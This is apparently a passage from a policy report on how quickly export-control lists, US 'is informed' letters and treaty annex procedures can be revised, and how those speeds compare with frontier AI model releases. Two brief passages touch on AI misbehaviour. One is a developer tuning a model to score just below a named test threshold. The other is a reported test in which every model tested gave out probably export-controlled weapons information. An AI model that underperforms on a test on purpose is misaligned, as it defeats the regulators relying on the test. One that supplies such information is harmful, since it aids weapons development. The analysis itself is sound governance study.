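Members that wanted faster action could not simply remove Russia. An analysis reported by the trade publication WorldECR (2024) linked the long delays to the lack of an expulsion procedure. Some states instead began adopting matching national controls outside Wassenaar, especially on quantum computing and semiconductors.

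On 6 September 2024, the United States issued a rule that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes as a framework for export controls among a smaller set of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed new items, then waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the US entries, which they could do without Russia's consent.

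The European Commission followed about a year later, adding quantum computers and other items to the EU's dual-use list. Holland High Tech (2025), a Dutch industry body, cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had made such a move without international consensus.

Matching controls avoid the veto, but the US rule still came about two and a half years after the invasion, and the EU's about three and a half. No government has to match another's list, and exporters may face different wording in each country. The method works best where a few countries make nearly all of the product, as with advanced chipmaking equipment.

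### CoCom kept its target outside

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which dated from 1949 and met regularly to decide which goods members could sell to the East. Any member could veto a change to CoCom's lists, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and other security threats. NTI says Wassenaar has no such veto, but in practice Wassenaar's lists also change only by consensus.

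CoCom and Wassenaar differ mainly in licensing and membership. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a study for the US Congress, explains that CoCom could stop a member from exporting a listed item. Wassenaar's members make their own licensing decisions, so one may sell an item that another has just refused to sell.

CoCom's members also had a common target, the Soviet Union, which had no vote on the controls. Consensus is much riskier when a likely target of the controls can vote on them, as Russia can in Wassenaar.

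### A decade of limits on computers

The closest precedent for controls on fast-improving AI is the US attempt to restrict exports of powerful computers. These computers could help design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, but later commercial machines improved so quickly that the government had to keep raising the performance limit.

The Bureau and its predecessor measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from a machine's design rather than from its speed on a real task. In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence. The next year, the United States raised the limit to 500 under CoCom and to 2,000 under a separate agreement with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. Japan protested that the Americans had acted alone, and raised its own limit to only 1,500.

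In January 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in tier 1 needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea in tier 4 could buy almost nothing. The main dispute was over tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Until 2000, the limit for these countries was higher for civilian buyers than for military ones.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Notes |
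|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | One limit, before the tiers |
| 1993 | 500 | 500 | CoCom limit; 2,000 under the agreement with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | One general limit |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | Tier 3 from here on |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | Military limit in force from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | Civilian limit in force at once, military limit in August |
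| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | In force at once |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | In force from 5 March 2002 |
| February 2006 | New measure | New measure | Weighted teraflops replaced MTOPS |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months. AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling about twice as fast in February 2026, although the units are not directly comparable.

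### Congress adds a waiting period

Congress thought the 1996 limits too loose, especially after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997, it required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department had 24 hours to pass the notice to the other agencies, which had 10 days to object. The sale could go ahead without a licence unless there was an objection, according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*.

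The president could raise this notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect US security.

A half-year wait was long for computers, which were improving quickly. The president announced a notification level of 12,500 MTOPS in February 2000, and it took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later, on 30 August, he sent Congress a report justifying a new level of 28,000. One House bill, *HR 3680*, proposed cutting the wait to 30 days, but in October 2000 Congress shortened it to 60, not counting days after a final adjournment. The 2002 limit took effect 62 days after its announcement.

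The 10-day and 60-day rules divided the work sensibly. Agencies could handle a single sale within days by staying silent, while changing the general limit required published reasons, though the quality of those reasons was the weak point.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, repeatedly reviewed the limits on computer exports and found that officials had often misjudged the market in both directions.

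The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control worldwide, and that machines of about 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence for this. GAO's own research suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Officials could not explain why they chose 2,000 as the military limit. The looser rules cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

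By 1999, officials were setting limits according to what the industry expected to sell next. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, explains that officials set the July 1999 limits in anticipation of machines with four and eight Pentium processors, which manufacturers expected to sell a year later. Officials justified the changes by arguing that such computers were "widely available" and therefore uncontrollable, but neither the law nor the regulations defined the term. When GAO asked for definitions, the Commerce Department defined "controllability" but not "widely available".

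Looking ahead made sense because a limit that matched current products would have been out of date after a six-month wait, but it made the government depend on forecasts from companies that wanted to export.

The forecast behind the 2002 limit was badly wrong. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, capable of about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they told GAO, the industry had made its case informally.

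In 2000, officials made the opposite mistake. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. More than a year later, the government set its limit for a single machine at 28,000 MTOPS without accounting for clusters.

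Clusters took more labour to run, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they could not match a stand-alone machine of the same rating. The State Department nevertheless defended the 190,000 limit by arguing that clusters had made control impossible. The two departments therefore disagreed about whether clusters could replace stand-alone machines, which was the most important question in the case.

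GAO also found that officials had neglected military uses. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses of computers up to the new limit, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172. The 2006 report, which introduced a new performance measure, still did not fully address the three subjects Congress had specified, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

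McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, selling many of these to a civilian buyer in China would have required a licence, so some increase in the limits was clearly necessary. But the auditors' findings suggest that a fast procedure is of little use unless someone independently measures what people outside the restriction can already get.

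The AI equivalent of a cluster may be a set of weaker models working together, or an open-weight model with better tools. A limit on a single model's score would not cover either.

### Chips built to fit the rule

The United States faced a related problem when it restricted chips for training and running AI models. The Bureau's rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that met thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second.

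Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. By November, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It therefore needed no licence, but it was still very useful for AI.

The Bureau closed this gap in a rule it announced on 17 October 2023, about 11 months after the A800 appeared. The rule dropped the data-exchange test and relied on total processing performance and performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. The density test made it harder to avoid the rule by selling several smaller chips instead of a large one.

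Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip whose processing performance was just below the new limits. But it had very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, this time because of its memory and data-exchange speeds. Officials began to allow sales that summer.

In January 2026, the Bureau also agreed to consider exports of stronger chips to China case by case if the chips stayed below set levels of processing performance and memory bandwidth. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports.

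A manufacturer can redesign a product around any published number, and it will usually give up whichever quality matters least to its customers. AI developers could do the same with a published capability threshold, for instance by training a model to score just below it on the named test. A rule also has to specify whether testers measure a model with or without its safeguards.

### Limits that adjust themselves

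Regulators can avoid repeated amendments by tying the limit to a benchmark that changes as technology advances. The Bureau tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list but exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each time someone published a stronger open-weight model, the limit would rise without a vote or a new rule.

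This design almost eliminates the time needed to revise the list when lifting a control. Based on general measures of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a new closed model's weights would have come off the list about three or four months after release. But because cyber abilities take longer to spread, a test of general ability could remove a model from the list while its hacking skills were still well ahead of those of any downloadable model. Comparing each dangerous ability separately would avoid this but require more testing.

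The exemption also gave foreign developers some influence over US controls, because a strong Chinese open-weight release would loosen them. Loosening them is reasonable if the open model really has the same abilities as its American equivalent, since requiring a licence for the American model would then protect very little, but it is less reasonable if developers have tuned the open model to the tests.

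The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before most of its requirements applied, so nobody could learn how well the design worked. The administration's stated reason, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, was that the rule had "stifled American innovation".

One proposal for chips would set the limit by comparison with foreign products rather than open ones. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 25 August 2025, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), recommended a "rolling technical threshold". The United States would sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best chip China could make itself in commercial quantities. This limit would rise only with Chinese progress, unlike existing policy ideas, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip, which would let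 the limit rise with American progress.

The threshold would use four measures that the Bureau already applied to chips: total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Each year, US intelligence agencies would assess what chips China could make, and the Bureau would reset the threshold. Using all four measures would make it harder for a manufacturer to comply by lowering one while keeping others high, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and H20.

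Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of the American total, counting both imported and Chinese-made chips. The cap would address a weakness GAO found in 2000, that limits on single machines did not restrict clusters. Chinese customers who rented American chips over the internet would face the same technical threshold, and cloud companies would check their identities and log their work.

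However, an annual assessment can be almost a year out of date, which matters less for chips than it would for AI models. The letter also does not define "marginal" or "commercially relevant scale" numerically, much as earlier officials had not defined "widely available". The intelligence agencies would have to estimate Chinese production accurately, and both the chip industry and its opponents would have reasons to dispute the estimate. The January 2026 chip rule used fixed numbers instead.

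### A letter to one company

The Bureau can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter than by updating any of these lists. In the letter, it tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately and that the Bureau can skip the usual steps of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments.

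The government has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are confidential and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China, and the public chip rule followed 42 days later.

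That sequence has merit for AI because a letter can block a dangerous export for a few weeks while officials write a rule that applies to everyone. The June letter to Anthropic departed from this pattern. It covered every foreign national rather than particular buyers, and no public rule followed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale, although Anthropic's tests showed that it could find the same flaws.

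Faster restrictions also came with less explanation. The 1997 computer law required the government to publish its reasons for loosening limits, and GAO could check them. When the government imposes a restriction by confidential letter, outsiders may not know what the danger is, what would end the restriction, or whether similar companies will face the same treatment. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on these points.

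### Is hosted access an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers soon questioned whether export law covers the use of a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of that law.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, US rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Giving a foreign employee direct access to model weights probably counts, but there is dispute over whether answering a customer's prompt also "releases" the model.

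Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to think that it does not. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The government could reply that a model's answers reveal more than an ordinary program's output. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers, so broad access can transfer some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though people can reverse-engineer it. It would therefore be odd if the possibility of copying turned hosted access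 into a release.

A different argument for the government is about individual answers. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, so if a model gives a foreign user such information, the answer itself may be an export, whether or not the model is. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers such answers and that the company running the model is the most plausible exporter.

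The article reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers for technical information about several kinds of weapons and military equipment, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. With help from an expert on arms-export rules, the institute judged that every model produced information that the law would probably control in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how much practical help the models gave.

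This is the government's best argument, but it does not fit the June letter well. The letter restricted two named models rather than particular kinds of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that those answers might help someone make. One of the regulations it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein, who thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, writes that the government would have to justify a total ban as a precaution against inadequate safeguards. The argument is also broad. If dangerous answers make a model subject to licensing, all four developers in the institute's test may already need licences.

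In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use. On balance, the case against treating all hosted access as an export is stronger, but no court has settled the question.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the order aside, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that it had a contractual right to use the model, according to *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026).

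The complaint argues that the order goes beyond the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls. According to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026), the complaint also argues that no category on the US control list covers access to models in the cloud. The only entry that might have come close covered model weights, and the administration had withdrawn it the year before.

The government lifted the ban a week after Legion sued, and the complaint appears to be the last public step in the case. Courts often dismiss a challenge once the disputed order has ended, unless the government is likely to repeat it. The Bureau may be able to send another such letter before any judge has ruled on the first. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau firmer authority, but only over technology already subject to export controls, so it would still need a procedure for adding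 models to the list and removing them.

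## How do treaties change their own terms, and how does that compare with list updates?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list and then leave each government to write it into law. A treaty can instead bind its parties directly, so a single decision can change the rules in every member country. But the parties must follow the treaty's procedure for changing its terms, and some of these procedures are much faster than others.

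### Amendment and ratification

Parties ordinarily change a treaty by amending it and then ratifying the amendment. A party proposes new wording, the parties negotiate and adopt it at a meeting, and each government then formally accepts it at home, often after a vote in parliament. The change takes effect only once enough governments have accepted it.

Ratification dates from a time when diplomats could not quickly consult their capitals, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. It stopped a representative from promising more than the government had authorised. Today governments mainly use the time between signing and ratifying to pass any laws they need before the obligation begins.

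Treaty amendments can take many years to take effect. Early shipping treaties usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment. As more countries joined, the number of acceptances needed rose, so amending a treaty often took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Governments amended the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments received enough acceptances. In 1974 they put all the changes into a new convention, which took effect in May 1980, about 14 years after the first amendment.

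The Chemical Weapons Convention is even harder to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must first support holding an amendment conference. The conference can adopt an amendment only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The convention has 193 parties, so at least 97 governments must ratify, and one slow parliament can hold up the change for everyone. A government that supports an amendment but expects difficulty ratifying it may therefore help more by abstaining.

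Negotiators do not always produce a text. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) to cut the production and use of chemicals such as CFCs. Its parties can use a quick procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

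An adjustment starts from a scientific and technical assessment. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet to decide on it. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority.

In 1987, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users most of the power. A 1990 amendment agreed in London, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote. Either group can block an adjustment, but a single country cannot.

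The result binds every party, and a state that voted against it can opt out only by leaving the protocol. The change takes effect six months after the official notification unless the decision sets a different date, according to the article reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The London meeting used both procedures, so it is a good test of their speed. The parties agreed the adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, just over 8 months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The parties wanted the amendment to take effect on 1 January 1992, but it did not have the required 20 ratifications by then. It took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting, and only for the states that had ratified it.

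Later meetings followed a similar pattern. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that adjustments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect for most of the listed chemicals on 5 August 1996. Adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect after about 10 months, while the Copenhagen amendment, the quickest in the protocol's history, took almost 19. Including the six months' notice before each meeting, adjustments have taken roughly 14 to 16 months and amendments at least 25.

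An AI agreement built this way could lower its limit for cyber abilities fairly quickly. But if a model became dangerous in a way the founders had not listed, the parties would need the slow procedure when they had the least experience of the danger.

### Silence counts as acceptance at sea

After the SOLAS amendments failed, IMO's members adopted tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object before a deadline. The 1974 SOLAS convention uses it for most of its technical rules.

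A proposed SOLAS amendment goes to all governments at least six months before IMO's safety committee considers it, and two-thirds of the SOLAS parties voting must adopt it. According to the text on i-law, a database of shipping law, the amendment counts as accepted after two years, unless two-thirds of the parties voting choose a shorter period of at least one year. It fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A few countries with very large fleets can therefore block a change that most governments accept.

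The amendment takes effect six months after acceptance for every party that has not objected. A government that needs more time can also exempt itself for up to a year by giving notice before the amendment takes effect.

The old rule counted silence as refusal, so a busy ministry could defeat an amendment by not replying, whereas the new rule counts only deliberate opposition. If every government answered every proposal, the two rules would produce almost the same results, because two-thirds support is enough under both.

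IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. For example, governments adopted major changes to the treaty on seafarers' training in July 1995, and these took effect on 1 February 1997, almost 19 months later. The changes gave IMO authority to vet how countries train and certify their crews, which suggests that quite large changes can be made this way.

### The shipping climate rules

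Tacit acceptance begins only after the parties adopt a text, so determined opponents try to prevent adoption. In 2025, IMO members agreed on a carbon-pricing system for shipping, to be added to an annex of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the system's formal adoption later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

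Members voted in October 2025 to postpone the decision by a year, but they did not hold the adoption vote when they met again in London. *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the talks ended on 4 December 2026 with a three-page outline and no legal text. It also cites a Financial Times report that a US official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan. The adoption session could resume in October 2027, and critics do not expect any rules to take effect before 2030.

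Some of the opposition was about procedure. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations argued that mandatory payments do not belong in the MARPOL annex. If they are right, governments would need a different legal route to require them. The argument may be partly tactical, but an annex that can change quickly does need limits, and opponents of a costly change will test them.

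### Novichok and the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes, including its lists of chemicals. The parties first used it to add entries to these lists after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, from a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union reportedly developed and the lists did not cover.

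Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that Guatemala and Russia both raised the idea of changing the lists in April 2018. But the governments calling for a change did not fully appreciate that a state had to propose it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

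From then on, the Chemical Weapons Convention set most of the deadlines. The Executive Council in the table is the smaller group of states that oversees the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

| Day | Date | Step | Rule in the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 October 2018 | Three states submit the proposal | Any party may propose |
| 59 | 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's director-general evaluates it | Within 60 days |
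| 90 | 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it | Within 90 days |
| 175 | 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | Parties have 90 days to object |
| 407 | 27 November 2019 | The conference of all parties approves it | At the next session after an objection |
| 420 | 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies the parties | No set deadline |
| 600 | 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 180 days after notification, by default |

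If Russia had not objected, the new entries could have taken effect in October 2019. The objection delayed them by about eight months, but Russia could not block them alone, because the conference can decide such questions by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails.

Russia used the delay to bargain. It had proposed listing other chemicals, but the Council voted that proposal down in February 2019, largely because one of the proposal's five parts did not meet the criteria. Burundi objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia dropped its opposition to the Novichok entries after the other states accepted a revised version of its proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference then approved both by consensus.

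The change took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), and no state had to ratify it. However, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives the date for Canada as 5 February 2021, eight months later, although Canada had helped to propose the change.

The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on any of the lists. Kelle notes that its structure combined features of several of the newly added chemicals.

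Using that agent was still illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. An AI agreement could also combine a general rule with a list, so a dangerous model would not be exempt just because nobody had listed it yet.

### Biological weapons reviews

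The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention relies on regular reviews. Article XII required a conference five years after the treaty took effect to examine how it was working and take account of new science. The parties have held a review conference roughly every five years since 1980.

These conferences have produced little binding change. They have mainly produced "additional understandings", which explain what an article means or how states should apply it, and recommendations for the next few years. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) adds that the parties have never really reviewed scientific developments systematically and in depth at these meetings, although the treaty requires them to consider the subject.

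The most serious attempt to add binding rules failed in 2001. The convention has no system for checking whether states comply, and negotiators had spent years drafting a protocol to create one. The United States rejected the draft in July. At the review conference that November and December, it proposed at the last minute to disband the negotiating group, and other delegations refused. The chair suspended the meeting for a year to prevent its outright failure, according to NTI.

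Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the parties created a working group and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) found in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that the parties disagreed deeply about what the group should produce. China, Iran and Russia mostly wanted a single, legally binding agreement, while the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU preferred to build on existing measures. One possible compromise would let each state join only the mechanisms it supports, but the parties would still have to agree to that model.

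By the end of August 2026, the group had five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) explains that the group must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the states parties, who will decide on any further action at the 2027 review conference unless they call a special conference earlier. Even if everything goes well, the result will be only a decision on recommendations, about 26 years after the protocol failed.

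The ban itself has held up much better than the review process. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" when they have no peaceful justification, so new techniques do not create an obvious gap. The main consequence of the failed reviews is that states still have no agreed way to check compliance.

A fixed review date ensured that governments met, but any state could still block a proposal and keep the existing rules. Renewing the mandate of the small staff unit that supports the convention is an exception. The unit ceases to exist if the parties do not renew its mandate, so even governments that want no change have to reach an agreement.

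### Easier rules for technical details

In the Montreal, shipping and chemical weapons treaties, the basic obligations are hard to change, but technical details, often in an annex, can be changed through an easier procedure. Governments can then argue about a treaty's purpose once and leave the numbers and lists to people with more technical knowledge.

One objection is that states lose control over what binds them. A government may acquire an obligation its parliament never approved, or miss a deadline because a small ministry did not notice the proposal. Under the Montreal Protocol, it may have to follow a rule it voted against.

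Supporters of these procedures can reply that every state agreed to them when it joined. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, also stresses that binding rules are crucial for safety at sea. The treaties then protect consent in different ways:

- **Opt-outs.** A state that objects to a SOLAS amendment in time does not have to follow it.
- **A second decision.** An objection under the Chemical Weapons Convention sends the proposal to a conference of all parties.
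- **Group majorities.** Developing countries can block a Montreal adjustment together, as can the other parties.
- **Limits on subject matter.** The easier procedure cannot change the main articles of SOLAS or its first chapter. In the chemical weapons annexes, it covers only administrative and technical matters, and it cannot touch the part on challenge inspections, which states can request at short notice when they suspect cheating.

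These protections answer most of the objection when the change is technical. They are less convincing when the change is expensive or affects national security. Lowering a capability threshold for AI models, for example, could take a company's main product off the market, even though the threshold may look like a technical number.

Opt-outs would also be riskier for AI than for shipping. A ship registered in an objecting country still has to visit other countries' ports, where officials can inspect it. If an objecting country is home to a leading AI developer, that developer can keep serving users elsewhere over the internet or release its model weights, and the restriction may achieve very little. The Montreal rule, with a demanding vote and no opt-out, would control access better, but the countries with the most advanced developers would have the strongest reasons not to join.

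### Treaty routes and export-control routes compared

The first table compares who controls each procedure and what a dissatisfied party can do. The last three rows summarise the export-control routes.

| Route | Who proposes | Who can block | Whom the result binds | What an objector may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal amendment | Any party | More than a third of those voting, or too few ratifications | States that ratify | Refuse to ratify |
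| Montreal adjustment | Any party | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | All parties | Vote against, then comply or leave |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Any party | More than a third of those voting; later, more than a third of parties or the owners of half the world's tonnage | All parties except objectors | Object before the deadline and stay outside the change |
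| Chemical weapons annex | Any party | More than a third of those voting at the conference | All parties | Send the proposal to the conference |
| Biological weapons review | Any party | Any party | Nobody, legally | Withhold consensus |
| Wassenaar list | Any member | Any member | Exporters, once their own government adopts the change | Block it, or not adopt it at home |
| US rule | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Congress or a court | Exporters under US law | Lobby or sue |
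| US "is informed" letter | The Bureau of Industry and Security | A court, afterwards | The company that receives it | Apply for a licence or sue |

The second table converts revision times into model generations, using the average gap of two and a half months between Anthropic's releases. The treaty times run from the proposal and include the required notice.

| Route | Typical time (months) | Fastest time (months) | Generations, typical | Generations, fastest |
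|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal amendment | 31 | 25 | 12 | 10 |
| Montreal adjustment | 14–16 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | 24–30 | 24 | 10–12 | 10 |
| Chemical weapons annex | 12 without an objection; 20 for Novichok | 9 | 5–8 | 4 |
| Biological weapons review | 60 between meetings | No binding change so far | 24 | None |
| Wassenaar list, to US law | 14–27 from the informal vote | 14 | 6–11 | 6 |
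| US rule | 11 for the 2023 chip rule, from the first A800 sales offers | 2 for the 2002 computer limit, from its announcement | 4 | 1 |
| US "is informed" letter | Same day | Same day | 0 | 0 |

The fastest times for adjustments, tacit acceptance and the chemical weapons annex are what the treaties allow under their standard waiting periods, not times governments have achieved. If a generation requires a leap as large as the one from April to November 2026, every figure in the last two columns falls by almost two-thirds.

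The better treaty procedures are about as fast as a Wassenaar update, and they bind many more countries. But changing an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention takes at least nine months, and restricted cyber abilities are likely to spread in four to seven. So a treaty that listed individual AI models would usually be out of date before each new entry took effect.

Fixed waiting periods account for much of this time. Under the chemical weapons procedure, an unopposed change takes up to 360 days, including 90 days for objections and 180 days before the change takes effect. Factories and customs offices may need those 180 days to prepare. A developer that provides hosted access can change a customer's permissions within hours, so an AI agreement could cut the final wait to a few days, which would reduce the total to about six months. The convention already lets its parties choose a different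 final period for each change, and the Montreal Protocol does the same for adjustments.

### Slower technologies and easier inspections

These treaties may suit AI less well than the comparisons suggest, because they regulated things that changed slowly. A merchant ship stays in service for decades. Reports of Novichok agents had circulated for years before the Salisbury attack, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had discussed them in 2011 but lacked reliable information. A 600-day procedure was slow as a response to an attack, but short compared with the time such weapons had existed. Nobody has tested any of these treaties on a technology whose dangerous abilities can change several times in a year.

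Regulators could also inspect what they regulated. Port officials can check a ship's certificates and prevent it from sailing if its condition clearly does not match them. After the Salisbury attack, an OPCW team collected samples, and several laboratories independently identified the same chemical. Fewer such checks exist for AI. AISI can test a model that a developer provides, but it cannot easily tell from outside whether the developer has since changed the model, and a model can improve without a new name, as Mythos Preview did. Stolen weights would be even harder to find, since a copy fits on ordinary storage devices.

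## When should a restriction expire by itself?

Under treaty procedures and export-control lists, a rule changes only when someone acts. A sunset clause instead ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Project Glasswing had no sunset clause, and by Anthropic's account, neither did the June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In *Temporary Legislation*, a study of American laws with end dates, Gersen (2007) points out that these laws differ from permanent ones only in what happens when legislators do nothing. This matters because passing any law is hard. Supporters of a temporary law must win a new vote to keep it, while supporters of a permanent one only have to block its repeal.

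### Why an end date can help

The oldest argument for sunset clauses is that they force a review. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for at most two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would make legislators regularly debate whether the country needed an army and give opponents a chance to warn the public.

Gersen also argues that temporary laws are useful for responding to new dangers. People tend to overestimate risks that are recent and vivid, and politicians come under pressure to respond before anyone knows much. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide on a long-term policy later, when they know more and the alarm has faded. This helps most when the first decision is likely to be wrong. If it was right, a sunset clause mainly gives the law's opponents an easy opportunity to end it.

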